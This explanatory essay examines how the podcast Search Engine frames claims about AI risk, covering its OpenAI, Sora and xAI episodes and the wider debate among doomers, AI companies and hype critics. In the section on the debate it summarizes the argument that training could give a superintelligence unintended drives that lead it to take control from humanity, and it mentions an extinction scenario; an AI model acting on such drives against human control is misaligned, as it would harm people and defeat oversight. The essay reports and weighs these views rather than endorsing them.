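# How PJ Vogt's podcast Search Engine treats claims about AI risk

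## The show, its AI episodes and how to read its framing

Search Engine is an American podcast in which the journalist PJ Vogt tries to answer one question per episode, usually with help from someone who knows the subject better than he does. Most of the questions have little to do with technology. Vogt has asked, for example, how sad the monkeys in the zoo are and who buys luggage at an airport luggage store. Since late 2023, though, he has repeatedly returned to the companies that build artificial intelligence. Some leaders of those companies make catastrophic-risk claims about their own technology, meaning claims that advanced AI could kill very many people or permanently take control from humanity. A general-interest host who covers these claims has to decide how much to believe and pass on to listeners.

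### Vogt and the format

Vogt made his name with Reply All, a show about life on the internet that he and Alex Goldman started in 2014 at the podcast company Gimlet Media. Sruthi Pinnamaneni worked there as a reporter and producer. In early 2021, Pinnamaneni was hosting and Vogt was editing a series about the mistreatment of people of color at the food magazine Bon Appétit. Before it ended, a former Gimlet colleague, Eric Eddings, accused the two of the same behavior, and they apologized and resigned, as The Slowdown recounts. Vogt then made Crypto Island, a show about cryptocurrency, and announced its successor, Search Engine, on the same feed in January 2023, according to Search Engine's episode index. He and Pinnamaneni created Search Engine, and she edits it.

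On its homepage, Search Engine offers answers to "the questions you might ask the internet when you can't sleep" and invites listeners to send in their own. An episode's title is often the question itself. One main guest, typically a reporter or an author, does most of the explaining. The two episodes on data centers that Pinnamaneni reported from the road are among the exceptions.

In each episode, Vogt talks with the guest and also speaks to the listener in narration, the scripted passages that connect the interview material. Narration is much better evidence of what the show accepts. A remark in an interview may be a reaction, or a way of getting the guest to explain something, whereas Vogt and his colleagues have written, edited and decided to keep each line of narration.

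Vogt presents himself as a curious non-expert on technical subjects, but he starts out suspicious of tech companies. The team's notes for an episode on nuclear power, which Audible's *Search Engine* page reproduces, advertise "one podcaster's heroic attempt to describe nuclear fission". In a 2026 interview, Dot Social's *Building the internet you want to find, with Search Engine's PJ Vogt*, he called himself "kind of a tech journalist" and then added another "kind of". He also said that most tech journalism now consists of documenting "strange and scary power".

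Vogt also told Dot Social that the show is a "hive mind" wearing a PJ Vogt suit, and credited Pinnamaneni with much of the curiosity behind a project on decentralized social media, so what sounds like his opinion is partly his team's. He said the team had recorded fantastic interviews for that project but could not make an episode of them, because a typical listener would have spent 45 minutes confused about what the guests were building. Instead, as an experiment, they set up a small social network with the technology podcast Hard Fork. The need to keep a typical listener from getting lost probably affects the show's AI coverage too, since a boardroom fight is easier to make into a story than an abstract argument about machines that nobody has built yet.

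### Who pays for it

Search Engine's team says about 60% of the show's funding comes from advertising and 40% from paying subscribers, and it hopes the subscriber share will grow. Membership costs $7 a month and includes ad-free listening and occasional bonus episodes. In Search Engine's *Unlocked* (2025), a recording of the annual meeting it normally reserves for members, the team discussed a tough advertising market and its own use of AI.

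Search Engine acknowledges in its published policy that many advertisers want what the industry calls a personal endorsement, in which the host tries a product and recommends it in his own voice. Under the policy, advertisers dictate the words of their ads but have no say over other coverage, and the team will run a story that would interest listeners even if it would embarrass an advertiser.

Vogt reads both ad copy and the show's own scripts, and only the show's scripts are evidence of what he thinks. The policy is a promise about editorial control only. It doesn't commit the show to telling listeners during an episode that the company under discussion has bought ads. No advertising policy could remove the ordinary incentive to choose subjects and titles that attract an audience, which a show with over a million downloads a month has whoever pays for it.

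### The dispute behind the episodes

Guests on AI episodes tend to be people already taking part in a debate that began long before Vogt covered it and has at least three sides.

People who warn of catastrophe begin with how developers make AI. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than designing it part by part as engineers design a bridge, and nobody writes its goals down. This contrast between growing a system and crafting one is central to Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The argument compares training to human evolution, in which natural selection favored people who left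 descendants, but people went on to invent contraception. If training can likewise produce drives that the trainers never intended, a superintelligence might act on those drives, and people would be too weak to stop it. Those who make this argument conclude that nobody should build something smarter than humanity before anyone knows how to determine what it will want.

In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs the same institute, discussed another danger, the power that such a system would give to whoever did control it. Opponents often call people like Soares and Bourgon "doomers", an informal and usually disparaging word for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

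Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, issue similar warnings and build the systems anyway. Their best defense is that if someone is going to build very powerful AI regardless, it is better for the leading developers to be people who take the danger seriously, test for it and publish what they find. This defense depends almost entirely on the premise that someone will build it regardless. A company that competes at the front also speeds up its rivals, so the defense weakens to the extent that restraint by a few leading companies would slow everyone down.

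AI companies can also make a great deal of money from a reputation for responsibility. In June 2026, On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou* reported that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public after being valued at nearly $1 trillion. The guest, technology critic Brian Merchant, discussed how the company's reputation as the ethical AI developer seemed to be paying off.

Hype critics reject both of these stories. They define hype as any claim about AI's power or profits that goes beyond the evidence and helps the people who make it, and they include predictions of doom because these also present AI as powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, argued this in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. Bender said that doomers and boosters agree that AI is a single thing, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how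 it will turn out. Hanna added that asking people for their probability of doom draws attention away from present harms, the damage that AI or its makers are already said to do. Her examples were fake pornography of real people, automated targeting in Gaza and software that judges students' exams.

Bender also told KQED about two habits of speech that a podcast listener can check for. One, which she calls "citations to the future", is excusing what a system does now by pointing to what a later one will do. The other is describing a computer system as if it had acted on its own, which hides the role of the people who built and used it.

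The two-sides-of-one-coin argument fits a company that warns about its own product better than it fits Soares or Bourgon, who have no such product to sell and want governments to stop the people who do. Part of Hanna's evidence that the camps overlap is also wrong. She said that *AI 2027*'s lead author works at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024, before he published the widely read scenario, in which one of two endings is human extinction. He left because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. A claim can be true even if it is useful to the person making it, so a motive is a good reason to ask for independent evidence but not a substitute for it.

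Other skeptics dispute the forecast rather than the motives of the people making it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport argued that people who fear superintelligence skip the step of explaining how anyone would build it. He said he would worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinced him that cloning dinosaurs was close. His supporting claim, that the best coding models struggled to get past basic demonstrations, is out of date in late 2026. It is still fair to ask for an explanation of how current systems would lead to superintelligence, though the gap between them is now much smaller.

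### The AI episodes, December 2023 to December 2026

The dates below come from the *Search Engine* pages of three podcast directories: Metacast for late 2024 and early 2025, Play Podcasts from then to May 2026, and Radio.dk for November 2026. The list includes episodes on related subjects, such as driverless cars and data-center power, but leaves out those where AI is incidental, such as a May 2025 investigation of iPhone messages that would not send.

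- December 2023: "Who should be in charge of AI?", on the stand-off between OpenAI's board and its chief executive, Sam Altman.
- October 25, 2024: "Should we be worried about OpenAI?", a return to the company a year later with the technology reporter Casey Newton.
- February 14, 2025: "What should we do about teens using AI to do their homework?", in which a teenager explains why he should no longer have to write essays.
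- October 10, 2025: "Cocomelon For Adults", on Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated videos.
- November 21, 2025: "Colossus 1", on what technology companies are buying with their enormous bet on AI.
- November 21, 2025: "Colossus 2", on the conflict between people in Memphis and Elon Musk's company xAI, and on how the AI boom finances itself.
- February 27, 2026: "Mysteries of Claude", on Anthropic, with the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus.
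- March 23, 2026: "Are you a good driver?", on the origins and the safety record of driverless cars.
- March 26, 2026: "The Trial of the Driverless Car", on the campaign in Boston to ban them.
- May 8, 2026: "Why are people excited about nuclear power again?", on reactors that will supply AI data centers, among other customers.
- Autumn 2026, probably October 23: "Is your new co-worker secretly North Korean?", on a job scam that AI makes easier.
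- November 11, 2026: "What the Jensen Huang scandal is actually about", on the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and his 2022 fight with Joe Biden.
- November 20, 2026: "Ask Me Anything: AI, Reply All, Secret Projects", in which Pinnamaneni puts listeners' questions to Vogt.
- November 25, 2026: "Should I take my money out of the bank?", on a cybersecurity crisis, with the security expert Alex Stamos; there is no mention of AI in the description.

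The list may be missing episodes between May 9 and November 5, 2026. The North Korea episode falls in that gap. Search Engine's homepage shows it without a date, directly before the November 6 episode, and the last date before November 6 on the show's published schedule is October 23. The Huang episode's notes on Radio.dk also link to an earlier, undated episode about Huang's rise. The show scheduled its next new episode for December 4.

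Even allowing for the gap, few of the show's episodes are about AI. Radio.dk lists 152 episodes in the feed, and the fourteen above are a little under a tenth of them. Catastrophic risk comes up even less. Among the descriptions from October 2024 on, only the one for the Anthropic episode raises the question of whether anyone can control an AI system. The worry in the October 2024 description is about a company and the man who runs it, and the other episodes are mostly about money, electricity, roads, schools and jobs. A description establishes an episode's subject and guest, but it is partly advertising and so is weak evidence of what Vogt concluded.

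### Five questions to put to an episode

A report frames its subject through its choice of question, speakers, emphasis and conclusion. Two episodes could contain the same facts about AI and leave listeners with opposite impressions, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

1. What is the question in the title? "Should we be worried about OpenAI?" allows the answer no. In the description underneath, the wording becomes how worried we should be, which takes some worry for granted. Titles also move around: the Anthropic episode is "Mysteries of Claude" in the podcast feed, while on the show's own site it is Search Engine's *Mysteries of a Chatbot* (2026).

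2. Who speaks? A company's employee, a reporter who has interviewed that employee and a resident who lives next to the company's data center know different things. When the guest is a reporter, a company's claim reaches the listener at third hand, through the guest and then through Vogt.

3. Which risk claims does Vogt assert, which does he attribute to someone else, and which does he dispute?

4. Does a skeptic get to answer? A skeptic in person counts for more than a host's paraphrase of one, and the skepticism has to be about the claim at hand. Someone who doubts that AI companies will ever earn back their investment has not thereby answered an argument about extinction.

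5. What verdict does Vogt give? He may state one in the closing narration, let the guest have the last word, or decline to decide.

The third question needs the most care, as an invented example shows. If Vogt said in narration, "AI could take control from humanity within ten years," he would be asserting the claim and would be responsible for its accuracy. If he said, "The company's founder told me that AI could take control from humanity within ten years," he would be attributing the claim, and his sentence would be true as long as the founder had said so, even if the founder was wrong. If he added, "but nobody I spoke to outside the company thought he had good evidence," he would be disputing the claim.

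Most journalism about AI risk uses the middle version, which is also the easiest to misread. A listener who hears an attributed claim several times, with no reply, may come to believe it even though the host never said it was true. Vogt can also pass a claim along without doing any of the three, by asking a guest what will happen when AI takes control. The question assumes that it will, and if the guest simply answers, nobody has to defend that claim.

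## The OpenAI episodes of 2023 and 2024

Search Engine's first two AI episodes were both about OpenAI, and both relied on Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer and co-hosts Hard Fork. The first is about who should control AI, and the second is about whether OpenAI deserves trust under Sam Altman, who gained power through the events covered in the first.

### The firing of Sam Altman

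OpenAI's board fired Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. It had the power to do so because it ran the nonprofit that controlled the fast-growing business selling ChatGPT. About 90% of the 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him, Microsoft intervened to support him, and he returned within five days.

Search Engine released *Who should be in charge of AI?* on December 1, 2023. In the episode description, the show calls the affair "a very brief, very absurd revolution" and promises to address a "quite real question" that "might be animating" the events. That description is the only part of the episode available in the show's own words from the time, so the best evidence of how Vogt told the story is the recap he narrated a year later at the start of the second OpenAI episode.

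The recap describes OpenAI as "like a tech company with a doomsday switch built into it", because the nonprofit could seemingly disable the business if it started to endanger society. On this account, the board pressed the switch when it fired Altman, and his return showed that it didn't work. The story then raises a question about government, because if directors with the formal power to remove a chief executive can't keep him out against the wishes of his staff and his largest investor, it is unclear who could restrain him. According to an unsigned, machine-written summary, *Who should be in charge of AI?* (2023), the episode goes on to compare several models of governance, including government oversight, but such a summary is weak evidence of what anyone said.

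The recap makes the firing sound more like a safety decision than the evidence supports. Vogt says that Altman was "temporarily deemed too dangerous to run his own company". Newton reported that November, in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, that the board's stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the ...", and wrote that the real reason was still confusing. Directors can stop trusting an executive without believing that he is about to release something terrible. In the second episode, Newton adds that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had written Altman a private memo questioning his management and had taken her concerns to the board. He understands that this complaint about management weighed heavily with the directors. "Too dangerous" is therefore Vogt's own reading, and it is less careful than the 2023 description, which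 used the phrase "might be animating".

The title question doesn't depend on that reading, though. A person who worries about jobs or copyright, and doesn't expect AI to kill anyone, could still think it matters enough to need someone in charge.

### A year of incidents

*Should we be worried about OpenAI?* followed on October 25, 2024. The transcript on Metacast is machine-made and doesn't label speakers, but Vogt's narration is easy to recognize because he calls Newton "Casey" there.

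Vogt opens by joking that OpenAI "has not turned on an army of terminators to kill us all", the closest his narration comes to describing a catastrophe. He asks how concerned he should be about erratic behavior at the company leading the field if AI can really change the world. OpenAI made nobody available, so he called Newton, who began with how well the business was doing. Monthly revenue had reached $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the start of 2023. Vogt answered that he saw as many stories about OpenAI "tripping over its clown shoes" as about its models improving.

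**Exit agreements.** Newton says that OpenAI had made departing employees sign nondisclosure agreements and told them that it could take back their equity if they refused. When Vogt asks how unusual it would be for Facebook to do this, Newton says that it would be impossible. Vox had broken the story that May. According to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement banned former staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed was a violation. Vogt reads out OpenAI's denial that it had ever canceled anyone's vested equity and says that the company backtracked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirms this, reporting that OpenAI had freed most former employees from the clauses. Newton also passes on Altman's statement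 that he hadn't known about the threat. The episode presents Altman more favorably than the public record did, because it leaves out Vox's follow-up, which showed his signature on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity.

This incident bears more directly on catastrophic risk than the others because the agreements had discouraged some of the people best placed to judge the danger from talking about it. Vogt recognizes this, saying that people on what he calls the "let's stop this from screwing up the world team" keep quitting and can't explain why.

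Newton replies that reporters have nevertheless pieced together what worried them. They thought OpenAI had launched products without enough testing and sped up a race that would probably end badly, because the field is much closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to build it safely. Vogt responds with a story about ChatGPT refusing to identify a celebrity in a picture, and takes Newton to mean that companies in a hurry might override sensible rules like that one. Newton says, "Exactly." The conversation has moved from a machine that nobody can control to a privacy rule in a consumer product, and neither man has examined whether the larger claim is true.

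**The Scarlett Johansson voice.** In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a flirtatious voice for ChatGPT that sounded to many people like Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Newton recounts that Altman had asked her to provide a voice, she had declined, he tried again just before the demonstration, and he posted the single word "her". Vogt says that this was the incident that stuck with him, because its message was "a kind of impunity", and that it gave him "a little bit of future nausea". *Episode Austin vs Linch on OpenAI* discusses reports that OpenAI had commissioned the voice before it first approached Johansson, but Newton and Vogt don't mention them. These reports weaken the suspicion that the company sought an imitation after she declined, but they don't explain away Altman's post.

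OpenAI had developed a way to detect text written by ChatGPT but hadn't released it. Newton reads out the company's explanation, that the method carried risks it was still weighing, and then the Wall Street Journal's suggestion that students who couldn't cheat would stop paying $20 a month. In his narration, Vogt treats this possible motive as fact. He describes OpenAI accepting "a bunch of grubby $20 bills from high schoolers" and calls this unethical enough that "you'd probably fire a babysitter over it". In the same passage, he says the episode's test is whether to trust OpenAI as an unusually ethical company as well as a profitable one.

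Newton says that Altman controlled at least $2.8 billion in holdings, mostly in start-ups, and had borrowed against them to invest more. Altman owned no equity in OpenAI, so the worry was that OpenAI might do deals with companies in which he had a stake. Vogt says he was once willing to believe that Altman was an unusual person who didn't much want money or power, but now feels somewhat disabused. Newton offers a generous explanation, that Altman wants to solve big problems, and a less generous one, that he is attracted to the power that would come from inventing a technology that does all later inventing by itself.

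Vogt compares OpenAI's turnover to that of "a Halloween store in November". Newton lists people who left, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped force Altman out and then raised $1 billion for a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic to keep working on safety. Newton says that nothing comparable had happened at Google, Meta or Anthropic.

The departures are ambiguous evidence, however. Leike's move suggests a disagreement about safety. But Newton also jokes that most people who leave OpenAI start a company "that looks shockingly similar to open AI just without Sam", which would be odd if they thought the technology itself was the problem. His "glib answer" is that they think the problem is Altman. That explanation supports concern about OpenAI's management but provides very little evidence about superintelligence.

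**"Situational Awareness".** Only the last item is about the technology. OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher in his twenties, by his account for taking safety concerns to the board. In June 2024 he published an essay that Newton puts at 50,000 words. In it he argued that AI was improving so fast that it would change everything within a few years, and that almost nobody outside a small circle had noticed. Newton says it circulated in both the Biden White House and the Trump campaign.

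Vogt calls the essay "a crazy document" and asks Newton what he makes of it. Newton grants that its logic and graphs may have weak points and that it may dismiss possible limits on progress too easily, but he thinks there is something real in it. He then gives the skeptics' view that the whole thing is "a house of cards", and says he is "more or less persuaded" that technology smarter than very smart people is very close.

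This is the only forecast of superintelligence in the episode, but in the version broadcast, Vogt does not ask him why he believes it or what would change his mind. Instead, Vogt narrates a passage imagining a world where AI grows "at whatever pace it grows at" while OpenAI loses its lead. The discussion returns to which company will win, and Newton compares OpenAI to Fairchild, the early chip company whose departing staff founded Intel and other firms that outgrew it. No one in the episode explains how a superintelligence would come to harm people.

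### "Somewhat"

Vogt gives his verdict in narration: "I guess the answer for now seems to be somewhat." He hedges this conclusion and also limits it with two conditions, that AI really could be powerful and that safety is therefore important. If both hold, he says, the incentives in a race to dominate the market don't fit well with caution, and it is hard to imagine a very cautious company succeeding without some regulation.

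The argument about racing is better than the list of incidents that precedes it. The incidents are mostly about Altman and the company he runs, but the argument would apply even if OpenAI had a trustworthy chief executive, since a company that tests for longer releases later and may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Newton had given an example earlier, saying that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because Altman feared that Anthropic would release Claude first, and that ChatGPT's release started the race. If he is right, replacing Altman, or replacing OpenAI with one of its "fairchildren", would solve less than much of the episode implies.

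The argument goes a little too far. A reputation for caution can be worth money, as it later was for Anthropic, and it can attract staff. Two of the people Newton lists as leaving OpenAI, Leike and John Schulman, went to Anthropic. But a company with that reputation can still race, so this does little to reduce the need for rules. More importantly, Vogt never says what the regulation should require or whether one country's rules would be enough.

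Vogt then changes the subject, telling listeners he is "one of the people who both worries about AI and uses AI", and the last part of the episode is about this. Newton describes using Claude as a meditation coach. Vogt says he mostly uses ChatGPT to identify things in pictures, but recently asked it to tell him something about himself that he might not know. It answered that he was constantly trying to put structure around parts of his life that had none, and kept asking how long things should take. He thought a good friend might have told him that. He wants to be skeptical of these products and keep watching them, but he also finds them useful for now, before AI "possibly changes the world in ways I might not enjoy".

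Using AI probably makes it harder for Vogt to believe that it is all hype, since it has done something that surprised him. His experience is poor evidence about superintelligence, because a chatbot can make a shrewd remark about its user's habits and still be far from able to take control from humanity. Using AI also seems to keep his attention on present harms. He objects to Newton's comparison of AI with earlier labor-saving software, pointing out that people are often upset when their drudgery is eliminated because they lose their income too.

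Newton claims that every chief executive of every AI company believes capitalism will stop making sense. This claim needed a challenge, but nobody in the episode asks how he knows. He also says that the average person gets no vote on any of this, which leads Vogt back to the question of 2023. Vogt says that if undemocratic companies are going to rearrange a democratic society, it is worth noticing that they are becoming "more like monarchies" on the inside.

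### How good the case is

The episode opens with a sponsor's ad for SAP Business AI, a product of the German software company SAP. Just after Vogt promises "a fairly worrying warning manifesto", the show breaks for a longer SAP ad that sounds much like the rest of the show. In it, he interviews a listener, a web designer in North Carolina, about how AI helps her place line breaks in Japanese text. SAP isn't OpenAI, Search Engine's policy gives advertisers no say over coverage, and the script criticizes OpenAI, comparing it to a babysitter who deserves firing. Still, listeners who came for a discussion of whether to worry about AI also heard the host help sell it in his usual manner.

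OpenAI's absence matters a bit more, because nobody from the company is there to answer follow-up questions. Vogt discloses the absence, and he and Newton read out company statements on the equity and the detection tool. The people who had left OpenAI don't appear either, and Newton presents their views, as well as those of Aschenbrenner and the skeptics.

The skeptics probably lose the most from this. Six weeks later Newton set out their case at greater length in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which sorts critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He puts himself in the second camp. In his account, the first camp, which he associates with the psychologist Gary Marcus, reasons that language models only predict text and don't understand it, that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, that these limits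 are permanent, and that the companies will therefore never earn back their investment. Several of the people he described objected. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, complained that Newton never engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models. According to Willison (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the writer Benjamin Riley counted at least nine kinds of skeptic where Newton had one. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* said that critics are often left out of the conversation until the harms are too obvious to ignore.

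The episodes might have benefited most from a guest like Dave Karpf. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf argues that AI is real and the hype around it is manufactured, a position that fits neither of Newton's camps. His position also bears directly on whether to trust OpenAI. Vogt and Newton judge the company against its early warnings that it was building something powerful and dangerous, and find that its conduct falls short, but they don't ask whether the warnings were themselves good marketing.

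In the episode's defense, Newton raises the main objection to his own view. He says that some listeners will think he has "fallen for all of the hype", and that his view may just reflect the people he talks to at dinners in San Francisco. That is more candid than most forecasters are, though he also answers the objection himself and nobody follows up. A better defense is that Vogt's verdict doesn't depend on Newton's forecast. Someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance could accept everything Vogt says about racing, and someone who gives it no chance would still have the equity threats to worry about. But this doesn't defend the forecast itself, which came from the only expert present and which nobody disputed.

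Newton said skeptics expected GPT-4's successor to reveal a slowdown. Two years later, that slowdown hasn't happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to a METR figure cited by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw no very large jump, but calculated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 the year before. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 14 and a half hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were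 improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newton's own forecast has held up much better than the skeptics', although "very close" gives no date and "most cases" covers more than software. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolating METR's chart overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do at 80% reliability by a factor of more than 30. The trend is more robust than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

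Marcus's own position has held up better than the one Newton described on the show. Marcus told Platformer in December 2024 that generative AI might keep improving, but probably only if developers added something beyond more data and computing power. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around when the first reasoning models arrived in 2024. Those models relied on a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

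## The episodes of 2025 and 2026 on Sora, xAI and Anthropic

Vogt ended 2024 "somewhat" worried about OpenAI, mainly because a race for the market leaves little room for caution. The AI episodes of the next year and a half cover what the competing companies did next. OpenAI started a social network, Elon Musk's xAI built a power plant in a Memphis neighborhood, and Anthropic tried to understand the AI it had built.

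### Sora

OpenAI released Sora, an iPhone app for AI-generated video, on September 30, 2025, and by October 3 it was the most popular app in Apple's store. A user types a request and gets back a realistic clip of about ten seconds, which can star the user or any friend who has given permission. The clips play in a TikTok-like feed. In Search Engine's *Cocomelon For Adults* (2025), Vogt says the app gave him "a little nausea about the future of the internet", and he wants to know how a company that claims to be creating machine intelligence ended up "detouring into the slop business". Slop is slang for AI-made content that floods places where people are trying to talk to each other. His guest is again Casey Newton.

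This time OpenAI answered, with a statement that Sora would bring people "joy, creativity, and connection" while the company worked toward AI that can function in the physical world. Vogt reads it out and calls the product junk food from the "we're-here-to-help-humanity company". Newton offers a more informative response, Sam Altman's reply to a person on X who had mocked him for asking for trillions of dollars to cure cancer and then launching a video feed. Altman wrote that OpenAI mostly needed the capital for AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort still went into artificial general intelligence. He added that it would be nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

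Altman thus presents the money as serving the mission. Newton worries that the company will change while it earns the money, a process he calls "Facebookification". He says about 700 OpenAI employees, including the executive in charge of its apps, used to work at Facebook. OpenAI had recently promised in a blog post that ChatGPT would help people get something done and then let them go. It launched Pulse, a personalized feed that people might check every day, the week before Sora, and added shopping to ChatGPT the same week as Sora.

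The products are better evidence than the head count, because Newton gives no total for OpenAI's staff and grants that not all of the 700 believed in Facebook's way of doing things. But neither he nor Vogt asks whether Sora earns more than it costs to run, which would test Altman's defense. Generating video takes a lot of computing power, so even a very popular feed could lose money and so not be paying for any science.

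Catastrophic risk appears in the episode mostly as a joke. When Vogt asks where the road to Sora began, Newton says it began with "a crazy and dangerous dream to build a machine god", which most of the people involved thought was a bad idea until each decided he could do it slightly less badly than the others. Later he sums up "the big crazy AI story" as the possibility that someone builds the machine god and "none of us have jobs anymore", so the danger he describes is now unemployment rather than loss of control. Newton also says that nobody in the industry completely understands its models, and that the people who make them talk as if they were growing orchids. Nate Soares and others start from this premise when they argue that superintelligence could kill everyone, but Newton uses it to explain why he can't say exactly how the videos got better before the conversation moves on.

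In his closing narration, Vogt is unusually doubtful about his own trade. He says social media harmed society so much that tech journalists now spend far more time on what a new technology might break than on what it might solve, in the hope that seeing a danger early is useful. He then asks, "Is that true? At all? I don't know." Instead, he asks himself what a technology is doing to him right now and whether he likes it. That's a sensible test for a video feed, because someone who dislikes the effect can delete the app. It works less well for harm to other people, such as the victim of a fake crime video, and it can't detect future dangers.

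### Colossus

Altman's excuse for Sora was the price of computing power, and six weeks later the show ran a two-part story about what that money buys. Sruthi Pinnamaneni reported the story and narrates nearly all of it, so Vogt gives his own views only in the introductions. In Search Engine's *Colossus 1* (2025), he says he believes AI is "a very useful, certainly socially transformative technology for bad and for good", and also that "we're probably in a bubble". He sees no contradiction, because to him a bubble only means that investors got too excited about something promising. Superintelligence comes up here as a sales pitch, with AI companies having promised that it will one day justify the investment.

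Pinnamaneni begins in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world and collected $895 million from them in 2025. Residents mostly tolerate the buildings. They also breathe little of the pollution, because much of the electricity comes from plants elsewhere in Virginia or in other states.

In Search Engine's *Colossus 2* (2025), Pinnamaneni turns to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and was expanding in Memphis toward a million GPUs, the Nvidia chips that developers use to train AI. At a conference that September, an interviewer asked Musk when adding more chips would stop being worth it. Musk replied that intelligence would keep growing until computers consumed most of the sun's energy, and eventually most of the galaxy's. Pinnamaneni concludes that the race has no finish line. She takes Musk's remark as an explanation of why the companies borrow so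 much, whereas someone who fears superintelligence would find it alarming in itself.

xAI raised $10 billion in 2025, half of it as debt, although it had very little revenue. Investors told Miles Kruppa, who covers AI finance for The Information, that such loans are fairly safe because the chips back them. If xAI can't pay, the lenders get the chips. The untested assumption is that Nvidia chips will hold their value for long enough to cover the debt.

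Nobody in the story knows how long the chips will keep their value. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and has borrowed heavily to buy chips, told Kruppa they last six years. Google, Amazon and Microsoft expect about three to five, and the head of the chip start-up Groq (no relation to Musk's Grok) says one to two. The lifespan affects whether lenders can recover their money. Suppose a lender advances $70 against $100 worth of chips, and the borrower repays it in equal parts over five years. A borrower who defaults after two years still owes $42. Assuming chips lose value evenly over their lifespan, chips that last six years are worth about $67 by then, which covers the debt. Chips that last three years are worth about $33 and chips that last two are worth nothing, so the lender takes a loss in both cases.

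The investor Paul Kedrosky argues that railroad track and optical fiber were still useful years after their bubbles burst, but a new generation of chips arrives every two or three years and makes the last one obsolete. CoreWeave answers that demand is so strong that it can rent out older chips again at high prices. That's a reasonable reply, since an outdated chip still works, but it depends on demand staying strong. If xAI defaulted because interest in AI had collapsed, other companies would probably be selling chips at the same time, and the collateral would be worth least when lenders needed it.

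Some of the deals are also circular. An ally of Musk's was raising $20 billion, most of it debt, for a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, and Nvidia was one of the investors. Kedrosky thinks a crash would reach ordinary people through life insurance and property funds. Kruppa is more cautious and sees only "pockets of bubble", though xAI concerns him. When Pinnamaneni asks him how Musk would justify the borrowing, he says it makes sense if xAI is building "a digital god" with infinite commercial potential. She calls this "almost religious" and asks what happens to people who don't share that belief.

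It's a good line, but it lets the show skip the question of whether AI will become far more capable than people. That question is about evidence, and calling the belief a faith doesn't answer it. The reporting shows that xAI's finances need an extraordinary outcome to work, but that has no bearing on how likely the outcome is.

xAI's first data center in Memphis was ready before the local utility could connect it fully to the grid, so the company brought in gas turbines, each the size of a house, and at one point had as many as 35 of them. Pinnamaneni reports that every running turbine released "an unknown amount of pollutants" into the air near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood of about 3,000 people. She gives no emissions measurements or health data. She does document that xAI ran a small power plant near people's homes for almost a year before the county's hearing on a permanent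 permit, without anyone publicly establishing what residents were breathing.

The Shelby County Health Department held that hearing in April 2025 at Fairley High School, where students were among those who spoke against the turbines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Local Reporter Neil Strebig on Covering xAI's Expansion in Memphis and Beyond*. Brent Mayo, speaking for xAI, was booed constantly as he read out talking points, including one about tens of millions of dollars in local tax revenue. He then left through a side door. Pinnamaneni confirms that xAI will pay $25 million in its first year, with $3 million promised to Boxtown and the neighborhoods nearest the site. She reports no answer from the company about emissions. The closest is from Ted Townsend, who helped bring xAI to the city. He says that the company built responsibly and "by the letter of the law", and that he wouldn't change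 anything.

A few months later, xAI got its permit. For its second data center, it put dozens more turbines about a mile south of Memphis, just over the state line in Mississippi.

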